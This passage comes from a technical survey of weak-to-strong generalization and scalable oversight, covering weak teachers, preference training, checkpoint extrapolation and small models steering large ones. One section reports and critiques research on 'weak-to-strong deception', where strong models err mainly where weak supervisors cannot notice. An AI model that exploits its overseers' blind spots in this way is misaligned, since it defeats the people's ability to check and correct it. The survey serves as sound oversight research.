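Their student was Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers split the training questions in half and fine-tuned each teacher on correct solutions to one half. Each teacher then wrote solutions to the other half, for which the student saw no correct answers. These are the GSM8K results with the weakest teacher, Gemma 2B.

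| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.2% |
| Student, prompted without examples | 18.4% |
| Student, trained on all the teacher's solutions | 29.0% |
| Student, prompted with four of the teacher's solutions | 56.5% |
| Student, trained on a selected set of solutions (best version) | 60.1% |
| Student, after further preference training | 64.5% |

The PGRs in the paper imply a strong ceiling of about 72%. With that ceiling, training the student on all of the teacher's solutions gives a PGR of 0.08, while showing it four solutions without training it gives 0.67. Those four were a random sample from a teacher that is usually wrong, so they probably helped mostly by showing the student how to set out a solution.

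To select better training data, the researchers kept only the questions on which the teacher and the prompted student reached the same final answer. The shared answer was right 88% of the time. The student scored 42.9% when trained on the teacher's solutions to these questions and 59.2% when trained on its own.

This comparison separates the effect of wording from the effect of errors better than anything else in the study, and it shows that training a strong model to write like a weak one does harm, as wrong answers also do. The questions and final answers were identical, and when GPT-4o checked a sample of the solutions for faulty steps, it passed about 73% of the teacher's and 74% of the student's. Yet who wrote the solutions made a difference of 16 points in the student's results. Even when the researchers used the answer key to keep only the teacher solutions with correct final answers,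 the student reached 46.4%, about ten points below the prompted baseline.

In the last stage, the student answered each question ten times. If at least six attempts agreed, the researchers treated that answer as correct. They then built preference pairs, marking the teacher's solution as preferred if it matched the majority answer and as rejected if it didn't. They ran DPO on these pairs, starting from a version of the student that had trained on both models' solutions, and its score rose from 56.0% to 64.5%.

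The weak teacher helps here by supplying mistakes to avoid, while the student's majority vote decides which solutions to prefer. In a test with a different teacher, pairs that included the teacher's solutions added 3.6 points, whereas pairs made only from the student's own solutions gave no improvement.

The whole procedure closed about half of the gap between the prompted baseline and the ceiling. But a more careful choice of four examples raised the prompted score to 64.1%, almost the same as the fully trained model's. Although the researchers point out that such examples are difficult to find without an answer key, the result suggests that a better prompt could also have achieved much of what training did.

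The results were weaker on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student scored 10.0% after training to copy Gemma 2B's solutions, below the teacher's 11.6%. The full method reached 16.0% with ORPO, a variant of DPO, while DPO itself made the student worse. The test has only 500 questions, so each percentage point is five questions. The researchers also used ground truth when designing the method. They ran one round of solution selection on MATH instead of two because they had seen how inaccurate the selected training data were.

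They also tried newer models on OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems from several subjects, without fine-tuning the teacher on correct solutions. The teacher, Llama 3 8B, scored 11.8%. Llama 3 70B scored 8.6% when prompted with the teacher's solutions, 12.5% after training on all of them and 15.7% after the full method. The gain from 12.5% to 15.7% is ten more correct answers on 313 test questions. Without a ceiling for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the larger model's ability the full method recovered.

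### Following instructions

Quality is harder to define for ordinary requests, such as an explanation or a piece of creative writing, than for maths problems, where answers are either right or wrong. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tests ordinary requests with two pairs of models. In each pair, a 3-billion-parameter teacher writes answers for a student of 7 or 8 billion. All of the models had already learned to follow instructions, so the student's score before training on those answers serves as a prompted baseline. The scores below average several win rates from two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge.

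| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Copying the original teacher | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Copying, with a confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Copying the teacher after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Copying "contrastive" answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Plain copying harmed the strong model, and the confidence loss that had worked well on yes/no questions barely reduced the harm. Copying also lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 80.4% to 75.3%, even though the training covered general instructions rather than maths, so the harm didn't just reflect the judge's preferences.

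The contrastive method compares the teacher's token probabilities before and after preference training. It gives each candidate token the score

(1 − α) × log(after / before) + α × log(after)

and picks the highest, having first excluded tokens that the tuned teacher considers very unlikely. Suppose preference training left token A at a probability of 0.4 and raised token B from 0.1 to 0.3. With α at 0.5, A scores −0.46 and B scores −0.05, so the method writes B, although the tuned teacher considers A more likely. The resulting answers exaggerate whatever preference training changed in the teacher. The student copies them and then trains with DPO to prefer them to its own.

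The improvement doesn't depend on a single judge. GPT-5 and human raters, who rated a tenth of the data, both ranked the methods in the same order, though GPT-5 gave lower scores. Accuracy on the exam-style benchmarks stayed within about a point of where it started, so the method seems to have made responses more appealing or more helpful without making the model better at those benchmarks.

But the preferences came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, not from the weak model itself. The reward model scored five of each teacher's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the teacher to prefer the best to the worst. That reward model is larger than either teacher and at least as large as either student. After this tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher averaged 37.8, higher than the untrained 7-billion-parameter student, and the Llama teacher also scored higher than its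 student. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can pass on a larger reward model's preferences, but much weaker evidence about whether a student can overcome the errors of an overseer that is worse at the task. No student was trained directly on the reward model's choices, so there is no ceiling from which to calculate a PGR.

### Preferences from a weak model

A weak model can also choose between existing answers, and the student can train on its choices with a method such as DPO. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* with pairs of responses that differ in how harmless they are. Each weak model learned from 4,000 pairs with correct preferences and then judged another 4,000. The student first imitated the responses the weak model chose, then trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token so that longer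 responses have no built-in disadvantage.

Students trained as reward models on the same data beat their weak supervisors in most cases. With preference training, students of the two weakest supervisors, the smaller versions of GPT-2, failed to match those supervisors, and better supervisors didn't produce consistent gains either. The comparison is imperfect because the reward models learned from the supervisor's probabilities, while the preference-trained students saw only its choices. Still, the results suggest that success with labels may not carry over when the same judgments train a model that generates text.

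The test counted how often the student gave the better of two existing responses the higher average probability. The student wrote nothing during the test, so a model can pass it and still write something harmful that appears in neither response. The study includes a strong ceiling but no prompted baseline, so it doesn't show whether the students would have done better with instructions alone.

Yang, Shen and colleagues mainly studied what they call weak-to-strong deception. They added a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness, such as helpfulness, and examined the new mistakes this caused. A large share of these mistakes were on examples where a version of the strong model trained on correct preferences was confident and right, and the weak model wasn't. The share grew with the gap between the models. The researchers interpret this as strong models misbehaving where their supervisors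 can't notice.

The name implies more than the measurement supports, because the measurement records where the student's mistakes fall, not why it makes them. Weak labels are also least reliable where the weak model is unsure, so a student that only copies bad labels will make many of its mistakes there. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity in their results without a conflicting objective. When there is a conflicting objective, ground truth also enters the training, through either human preferences about helpfulness or a penalty that depends on the correct answer, so only the version without a conflict tests training on weak preferences alone.

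### Labels and answers against the six conditions

| Condition | Labels | Answers and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ground truth in training | Mostly met in 2023; not met by the agents or the trust filter | Mostly met in maths, though it influenced the number of rounds; met by weak preferences without a conflict; an outside reward model tuned the instruction teachers |
| 2. Weights change | Met | Met |
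| 3. Model better than overseer | Met | Met in school maths; not met in instruction following, where the tuned teachers started ahead |
| 4. Open-ended output | Not met | Partly met: students write freely in maths and instruction following, but weak preferences were tested only on existing pairs |
| 5. Reliable score, with both comparisons | Met on seven of the 2023 language datasets | Met in school maths; no ceiling for instructions and no prompted baseline for preferences |
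| 6. Human-like errors | Not met: small models supply the labels | Not met: small models supply the answers |

The 2023 language experiments remain the cleanest test of learning from a weak model's labels. They show that a student can learn a distinction from a supervisor that often gets it wrong, and they compare the student's performance with a ceiling and some prompted baselines. They are limited because the student only chooses between two labels.

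For answers, the school maths experiment comes closest, but prompting could have produced most of the improvement. The student writes freely, but the teacher finishes its solutions before the student's training begins and never assesses what the student writes. The same is true of the instruction experiment, which automatically treats the student's response as the worse one. In both experiments, the student can copy a bad answer but cannot learn which bad answers an overseer would approve.

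## What does extrapolating between two checkpoints show?

Extrapolating between two checkpoints of a language model often raises its scores on chat benchmarks with very little computation. The "weak" model in these experiments is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, not a weak overseer, so the results don't show that a weak overseer can train a stronger model. The experiments matter here mainly because they show what happens to an overseer's biases when researchers exaggerate the effect of its feedback.

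### How ExPO works

Zheng and colleagues call their method ExPO, for model extrapolation. It needs a checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning, with weights θ0, and a checkpoint of the same model after preference training, with weights θ1. For every weight in the model, ExPO then computes

θ2 = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0)

If preference training raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. A weight that fell from 1.0 to 0.9 would become 0.85. The result is an ordinary model of the same size, which takes no more compute to run than the original.

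To see why this might help, let ω(θ) be a score for how well a model with weights θ satisfies people's preferences. Over a short enough distance, the score changes roughly in proportion to how far the weights move. Preference training raised it by ω(θ1) − ω(θ0), so moving α times as far again in the same direction should add α times that amount:

ω(θ2) ≈ ω(θ1) + α[ω(θ1) − ω(θ0)]

This is a first-order approximation, so it treats the score as a straight line. It requires that preference training moved the weights only slightly, that α is not too large, and that moving in that direction leads to better answers.

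The first requirement is often reasonable. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, preference training moved the weights only about 1/28 as far as supervised fine-tuning had. For several systems, Zheng and colleagues also built models partway between the two checkpoints, and the models' scores rose steadily from θ0 to θ1. This result supports the approximation between the checkpoints but doesn't guarantee that the score keeps rising beyond θ1.

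The published scores allow a rough check of the straight-line approximation. After 20% of preference training, Zephyr's average score from a reward model had risen from 3.42 to 4.70. With α at 2.5, the formula predicts 7.90, but the extrapolated model scored 6.95. After 10% of training and with α at 8, the formula predicts 8.37, but the model scored 6.57. The approximation correctly predicts an improvement in both cases but overestimates its size, more so for the longer step.

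### Results on chat models

In the controlled test, Zheng and colleagues trained Zephyr with DPO on about 61,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had judged for preference. They compared the full run with shorter runs on part of the data. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, the chat benchmark described earlier, corrected for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Share of preference training | Without extrapolation | With extrapolation | α |
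|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | – | – |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 |

A model trained on a fifth of the preference data and then extrapolated scored four points higher than a model trained on all the data without extrapolation. It also took about 3 GPU-hours, including the search for α, instead of 12.

Training longer or at a higher learning rate on the same 20% of the data raised the reward model score less than extrapolation did. On a separate set of instructions, the 20% model scored 4.37. A second pass through the data raised this to 4.93, a higher learning rate raised it to at most 5.33, and extrapolation raised it to 6.08.

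Zheng and colleagues then applied ExPO to twelve published models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters that had already finished preference training. Every model's length-controlled win rate rose. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 21.2% to 25.7%, for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2. The median gain was about 2 points and the smallest was 0.3, equivalent to two or three more wins on the benchmark's 805 instructions.

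Some of the gains are much smaller when corrected for length. The win rate of InternLM2 20B rose by 10.1 points without the correction but by only 2.4 with it, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

### A second overseer chooses the step

Choosing α adds supervision that the formula doesn't show. In the controlled test, Zheng and colleagues tried several values, used a separate reward model to score the resulting models on 1,000 instructions, and kept the value with the highest average score. For the 20% model, an α of 2 clearly helped, but an α of 4 made the model worse than it had been without extrapolation. When α is far too large, the model writes gibberish or fails to stop.

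GPT-4's preferences therefore set the direction of the step, and the reward model sets its length. This somewhat favors ExPO in the comparison between 21.3% and 17.3%, because the fully trained model had no similar help from the reward model. With extrapolation, the fully trained model did have that help and scored 20.2%. The remaining difference of 1.1 points is about nine instructions, so the experiment is much better evidence for ExPO saving training time than for less training producing a better model.

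### Extrapolation amplifies biases too

The first-order argument applies to everything that preference training changes, so extrapolation cannot amplify the wanted changes without the unwanted ones. Suppose that training on an overseer's preferences makes a model's answers 2 points more accurate but adds 20 words of padding. With α at 2.5, the total change is 3.5 times as large, so the answers should end up about 7 points more accurate, with about 70 words of added padding.

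Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving the model a biased start. They sorted the training pairs by how much longer the preferred response was than the rejected one, and trained on the largest differences first.

| Training data | Reward score before extrapolation | After | Average length before (tokens) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random order | 3.59 | 5.82 | 262 | 541 |
| 10%, length-biased | 4.62 | 4.69 | 770 | 810 |
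| 20%, random order | 4.37 | 6.08 | 294 | 567 |
| 20%, length-biased | 5.05 | 5.11 | 748 | 875 |

The biased models gained almost nothing from extrapolation, and after 40% of biased training even the smallest step didn't help. Length also roughly doubled in the unbiased runs. The reward model initially gave the biased models higher scores, which suggests that its scores also favor length somewhat. If so, using those scores to choose α may not reveal when extrapolation exaggerates the length bias.

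Extrapolation can weaken other abilities, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Preference training made the partly trained Zephyr models better at TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but worse at the school maths problems in GSM8K. Extrapolation amplified both changes. The additional loss was usually smaller for the twelve published models.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests its own method for adjusting the strength of alignment and finds a similar drawback in conversation. As the strength setting rose from 1 to 2, the model's score for its first reply stayed at about 8.5 out of 10, but its score for the second reply fell from 7.39 to 7.06, below the 7.20 it had before alignment.

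Even a perfectly accurate reward can cause such side effects if it leaves something out. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages with automatic checks that did not require it to answer in the language requested. The model improved at maths and science, but on questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Extrapolating past the trained checkpoint would extend both changes.

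Extrapolation sometimes fails. Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of DPO, collapsed with α at only 0.1. Zheng and colleagues think it had probably overfitted to the reward model used in those rounds. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its supervised fine-tuned version usually failed too, perhaps because supervised fine-tuning changes the weights too much for the straight-line approximation to hold.

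### Extrapolating training on correct answers

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It trained three models on competition maths and saved a checkpoint after every step. Its method, RELEX, does the following for each block of weights.

1. It finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change in the early checkpoints.
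2. It measures how far each checkpoint has moved in that direction and fits a straight line to these distances.
3. It extends the line to a later training step and computes the weights there.

RELEX discards movement in other directions because it seems to be mostly noise, which a long step would magnify. These are the results on MATH when RELEX extrapolates from the first 15% of training for the two smaller models and the first 20% for the largest.

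| Accuracy on MATH | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Full training | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

Because these scores count correct answers, they are good evidence that this kind of training follows a predictable path and that much of its computation can be avoided. But the reward also depended on whether answers were correct, so the experiment does not show what would happen with an overseer who makes mistakes.

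Extrapolating along a predictable path works only up to a point. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, first rises and then falls as the extrapolated step gets longer. Two checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the direction, and a longer step magnifies the error.

Extrapolating between two checkpoints can also replace one kind of failure with another instead of producing a better model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolates between coding models and finds that, in one direction, fewer programs exceed their resource limits and more give wrong results, while the share of problems solved stays nearly flat. With further extrapolation, the models collapse.

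### Image generators that move away from a worse model

The same idea is popular in image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) runs a worse version of the model alongside the main one. At each step, the method compares their predictions and pushes the main model's prediction further from the worse one's. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) writes this as

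new prediction = good + w × (good − bad)

where w sets the strength of the push. If the good model predicts a brightness of 0.6 for some pixel, the bad one predicts 0.5 and w is 1, the new prediction is 0.7.

Extrapolation works when both models make the same kind of error and the worse one makes more of it, because the difference between their predictions then points away from the error. To test this explanation, the researchers took a well-trained image model and made two damaged copies, one worse than the other. When both copies had the same kind of damage, guiding the better one with the worse one restored the original model's image quality. The researchers don't recommend deliberate damage in practice, because it won't match a real model's flaws. *In-situ Autoguidance* gets the worse prediction without a second model, by randomly switching off parts of the main one.

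Bai, Sugiyama and Xie (2025) use the label in *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection* for a method that builds on the same assumption. Nobody has an ideal model to compare with a strong one, so they use the difference between a weak model and the strong one as an estimate of how the strong model differs from the ideal. Their method alternates between removing noise and reversing that process, and uses the estimate to steer the image. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use the label in *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance*.

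These methods steer the image while the model generates it and leave the weights alone. *Neon* (2025) is closer to ExPO because it makes a new model. It briefly trains an image generator on its own output, which makes the generator worse, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = original − w(degraded − original)

This is the ExPO formula with the degraded model as θ0 and the original as θ1. Unlike in ExPO, the researchers create the worse model on purpose, after training the better one.

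### What "weak" means here

ExPO uses the weak model only as a starting point for measuring a change, while image generation uses a weak model as an example of what to avoid. Neither use depends on the weak model's ability to evaluate anything.

Zheng and colleagues removed "weak-to-strong" from their paper's title and text in the revision of 8 April 2025, almost a year after they first posted it. They give no reason in the paper, but "model extrapolation" describes the method better.

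### Extrapolation against the six conditions

| Condition | ExPO on chat models | Extrapolated training with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ground truth in training | Not met in full: there is no answer key, but a second overseer, the reward model, chooses α | Not met: correct answers supply the reward |
| 2. Weights change | Met: preference training changes them and extrapolation extends the change | Met in the same way, with rewards in place of preferences |
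| 3. Model better than overseer | Not met in the controlled test: GPT-4 supplies preferences for a 7-billion-parameter model | Not applicable: an automatic check replaces the overseer |
| 4. Open-ended output | Met | Partly met: the model writes solutions freely, but the check is for correctness |
| 5. Reliable score, with both comparisons | Not met: a GPT-4 model judges the answers, and there is no strong ceiling | Partly met: correct answers determine the score and full training serves as a ceiling, but there is no separate prompted baseline |
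| 6. Human-like errors | Not met: GPT-4 supplies the labels, though the length test adds one plausible bias | Not met: the reward contains no overseer's errors |

The image methods that only steer generation also fail the second condition, and *Neon* has no overseer whose judgments could be wrong.

Extrapolating from an early checkpoint would still be worth testing under imperfect oversight. Zheng and colleagues suggest that extrapolation worked best from the 20% checkpoint because further training taught the model to favour longer responses. The students in the 2023 experiment also often performed best early in training, then began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. If models tend to learn the useful part of flawed feedback first, stopping early and extrapolating could preserve more of it. An experiment could use the non-programmer's code ratings from the earlier example and let the rater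 choose both the stopping point and α. The hidden tests would then show whether extrapolation had produced more working programs or only programs that the rater liked better.

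## How can small models steer a large one while it writes?

A small model can steer a larger one by shifting its token probabilities, choosing among its drafts, or taking turns with it on a problem. These methods often improve the large model's output, but they don't change its weights, so it learns nothing from the small model. The small models in the main experiments learned from stronger models, human raters or correct answers, so the results are weak evidence about overseers that make mistakes.

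### The reward inside a pair of models

Shifting probabilities and choosing drafts both depend on a result that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used to derive DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the RLHF objective given earlier, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and π_ref(y) the starting model's probability. Training looks for the π that maximizes

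average of [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

over responses drawn from π. To find it, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we substitute this for r(y), the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π*.

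With the rearranged equation, anyone who has both the tuned and the untuned model can also recover the reward, up to the constant β log Z, which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Suppose the untuned model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The tuned model then gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The logarithms of the ratios of tuned to untuned probability are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the rewards do.

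This log-probability ratio is the pair's implicit reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model has one, regardless of training method, because there is always some reward for which that model would be optimal. This is true by construction, so it doesn't show that the reward measures quality. If fine-tuning made a model's answers longer, longer answers will tend to get a higher implicit reward, whether or not anyone wanted them.

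### Adding the difference to a large model

Mitchell and colleagues call their method emulated fine-tuning. Proxy-tuning, from Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, uses essentially the same formula. For every possible next token,

new logit = large model's logit + (tuned small model's logit − untuned small model's logit)

Adding logits means multiplying probabilities, so we can get the same result by multiplying the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, then rescaling so the total is 1. Here is an example with three tokens.

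| Token | Large model | Tuned small | Untuned small | Large × tuned ÷ untuned | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.12 |

Tuning made B more likely in the small model, and adding the difference makes B the large model's first choice. C rises slightly, even though tuning didn't change its probability in the small model, because the three products add up to only 0.865 before they are rescaled to sum to 1.

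The formula is an approximation because the identity applies to whole responses, while emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning rescale probabilities at each token. An exact version would have to compare every possible way of finishing the text. Both methods also need models with the same vocabulary, since otherwise their logits can't be matched and added.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model names the wrong place. The large untuned model has the right facts but doesn't reliably answer the question, and may give the year of birth instead. The combination names the right place. Their results with Llama and Falcon models were consistent with this example, as a larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy and a larger tuned pair mostly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 judged both accuracy and helpfulness.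 On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error, although the researchers found GPT-4 right in 77% of the disagreements they examined.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks by steering the untuned Llama 2 70B with the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B.

| Benchmark | 7B chat model alone | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B chat model |
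|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Averaged over five measures, steering closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version, but on school maths it closed only about half. The prompts contained no worked examples, which makes the untuned model look weaker here than it is. In the maths experiment described earlier, Llama 2 70B scored 56.5% on GSM8K after reading four solutions from a weak teacher, which is more than either the steered model or the chat model scored here. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good prompt could have produced much of the improvement that came from the small models.

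A large model steered by a small one sometimes performs little better than the small one alone. When Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter coding model to steer Llama 2 70B, the combination scored slightly higher than the coding model alone on one programming benchmark (70.7% against 68.9%) and slightly lower on another (50.6% against 53.6%).

Steering seems to affect how a model approaches a problem more than what it knows. In GSM8K solutions, Liu and colleagues compared the probability of each chosen token with and without steering. The average increase was 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where only one number is correct. Mitchell and colleagues also found that most token probabilities barely change, while a few change a great deal. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses this pattern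 by intervening at only some tokens. It classifies guiding a much larger model with a small one as "weak-to-strong generalization", and reports that this pairing often needs even fewer interventions.

### Choosing among a large model's drafts

Weak-to-strong search, the method of Zhou and colleagues, leaves the large model's probabilities as they are and uses the implicit reward to select text. With Llama 3 70B, it works like this:

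1. The large model extends each of two drafts in two different ways, by about 30 tokens each time.
2. The small pair scores all four results. The score is the log-probability of the whole draft so far under the tuned model, minus its log-probability under the untuned one.
3. The search keeps the two drafts with the highest scores and discards the others.
4. These steps repeat until the drafts are complete, and the search returns the one with the higher score.

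Suppose one draft has a log-probability of −40 under the tuned model and −43 under the untuned one, so its score is the difference, 3. Another has −35 and −36, so its score is 1. The search ranks the first draft higher, even though the tuned model is less likely to write it, because tuning raised its probability by a larger factor.

Zhou and colleagues show that the score of an unfinished answer also reflects how good the finished answer should be if the tuned small model completed it perfectly. In practice the large model completes it, so the score is only a rough guide. The models exchange only text, so they can have different vocabularies, and the method works even if the large one is available only through a company's interface.

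Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The guide in the table is Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model from the extrapolation experiments.

| Length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 34.4% | 16.0% |
| Best of four complete answers, chosen by the guide | 36.6% | 19.6% |
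| Weak-to-strong search | 37.9% | 20.1% |

Zephyr wins only 13.2% of comparisons when it writes the answers itself. A second guide, Tulu 2 7B, wins 9.5% on its own and raises the two large models' win rates to 39.1% and 19.8%.

Much of the improvement with Zephyr comes from choosing the best of four finished answers, which accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained by Llama 3 and 3.6 of the 4.1 gained by GPT-3.5. The search matters more in some other cases. With Tulu as the guide, choosing among finished answers made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 slightly worse, while the search raised its win rate from 22.9% to 26.0%.

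Emulated fine-tuning barely changed the scores of models that had already learned to follow instructions. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 16.2% on its own, 15.5% with Zephyr as the guide, and 16.6% with Tulu. Search raised its score to about 19% with either guide. Emulated fine-tuning, which adds logits, may work best when the large model has not been tuned.

### Who taught the guide?

The guides' low win rates measure how well they write, but the search uses them to compare drafts. In judging whether a guide is a weak overseer, the source of its preferences matters more than its win rate.

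Zephyr's preferences came from GPT-4. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model first imitated conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four answers to each prompt. The highest-rated answer was labelled as preferred, and one of the other three, chosen at random, as rejected. The search therefore steers Llama 3 towards answers that GPT-4 would rate highly, and a newer GPT-4 model then judges the result. Two separate reward models also scored the search results higher, which makes it less likely that the gain depends entirely on one judge, although one of them comes from the same UltraFeedback project as Zephyr's preferences.

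In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters to steer larger models towards positive film reviews and better summaries. The same reward model both labelled the preference pairs used to train the small models and scored the steered output. On summaries, steering worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the large models directly. This shows that a pair of very small models can pass on a preference. But the researchers treated the reward model's scores as the truth, so the only errors in its labels were some random noise.

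A model can also recognize answers that it can't produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on routes through networks, where a valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model couldn't generate a single valid route. A guide that writes badly can therefore still give useful scores, so we can't infer from a low win rate that its judgments are poor.

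Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depended more on the exact words of a response than explicit reward models, which add an output layer that produces a score. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, but did about as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), however, found that they consistently did worse than explicit reward models. Sensitivity to wording could matter a lot for steering, because a large model from a different family may phrase good answers in ways that the small pair never saw in training.

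### Taking turns on a problem

Allspark, the method of Liang and colleagues, gives the small model a more active role. During training, two copies of a small model take turns adding to one chain of reasoning. One copy stays frozen and writes the final answer, while the other is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether that answer is correct. A larger model then replaces the frozen copy, and the small model isn't trained any further. The researchers call the larger model the "student", although the method never trains it.

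In one example, a 4-billion-parameter model is given the problem of finding the area of an octagon whose corners divide each side of a square into thirds. The square has a perimeter of 108 cm. On its own, the model answers 526.5 square centimetres, which is wrong. With a hint from a small partner model to treat the octagon as a square with its corners cut off, the larger model subtracts the four corner triangles, 162 in total, from the square's area of 729 and gets the correct answer of 567.

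The main results are on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The small partner, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion parameters. It raised the best accuracy of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 78.1% to 81.6%. With no further training, it also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points, and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 17.7 points at a medium thinking setting and 5.2 points at full thinking.

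These gains are promising, but part of the larger ones may come from how the test handled models that ran out of room to reason. When this happened to Kimi or Nemotron while working with the partner, the evaluation program stopped their reasoning and prompted them to answer. When they worked alone, they had to stop and answer without that prompt. The test used 96 puzzles from the public training set, with three attempts at each, so Inkling's gain is about ten more correct attempts out of 288. Working with the partner also cost an estimated 42% to 82% more than running Inkling alone at the same thinking setting.

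Liang and colleagues also checked whether any small partner would help. They paired a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

| Small partner | Maths | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Trained with Allspark | 96.1% | 82.8% |

The untrained partner and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning both lowered the larger model's accuracy. With the Allspark partner, accuracy was about the same as with no partner. The larger model answered one fewer of the 128 maths questions correctly and two more of the 128 reasoning questions. The researchers had also used these questions to choose which version of the partner to keep.

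An earlier test with Inkling gave similar results. Its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 66.7% with an untrained partner, and was 76.0% with a partly trained one. A weaker partner is distracting by default, and at that stage training helped mostly by removing the distraction.

Even a trained partner can pass on mistakes. In one exercise, the 4-billion-parameter model had to write a program that spells out the numbers from 0 to 99. It succeeded alone. When it worked with the smaller partner, the partner supplied a misaligned list of the words for the tens, the larger model used it, and the program printed "eighty-nine" for 99.

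### Is steering a form of weak-to-strong generalization?

Zhou and colleagues count their search as weak-to-strong generalization, and Liu and colleagues use the term in the same way for a test on GPT-3.5. They trained Llama 2 7B further on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about recent events, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the resulting change in Llama's predictions to GPT-3.5's predictions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Llama was the weaker model, but the new information it passed on came from the news articles.

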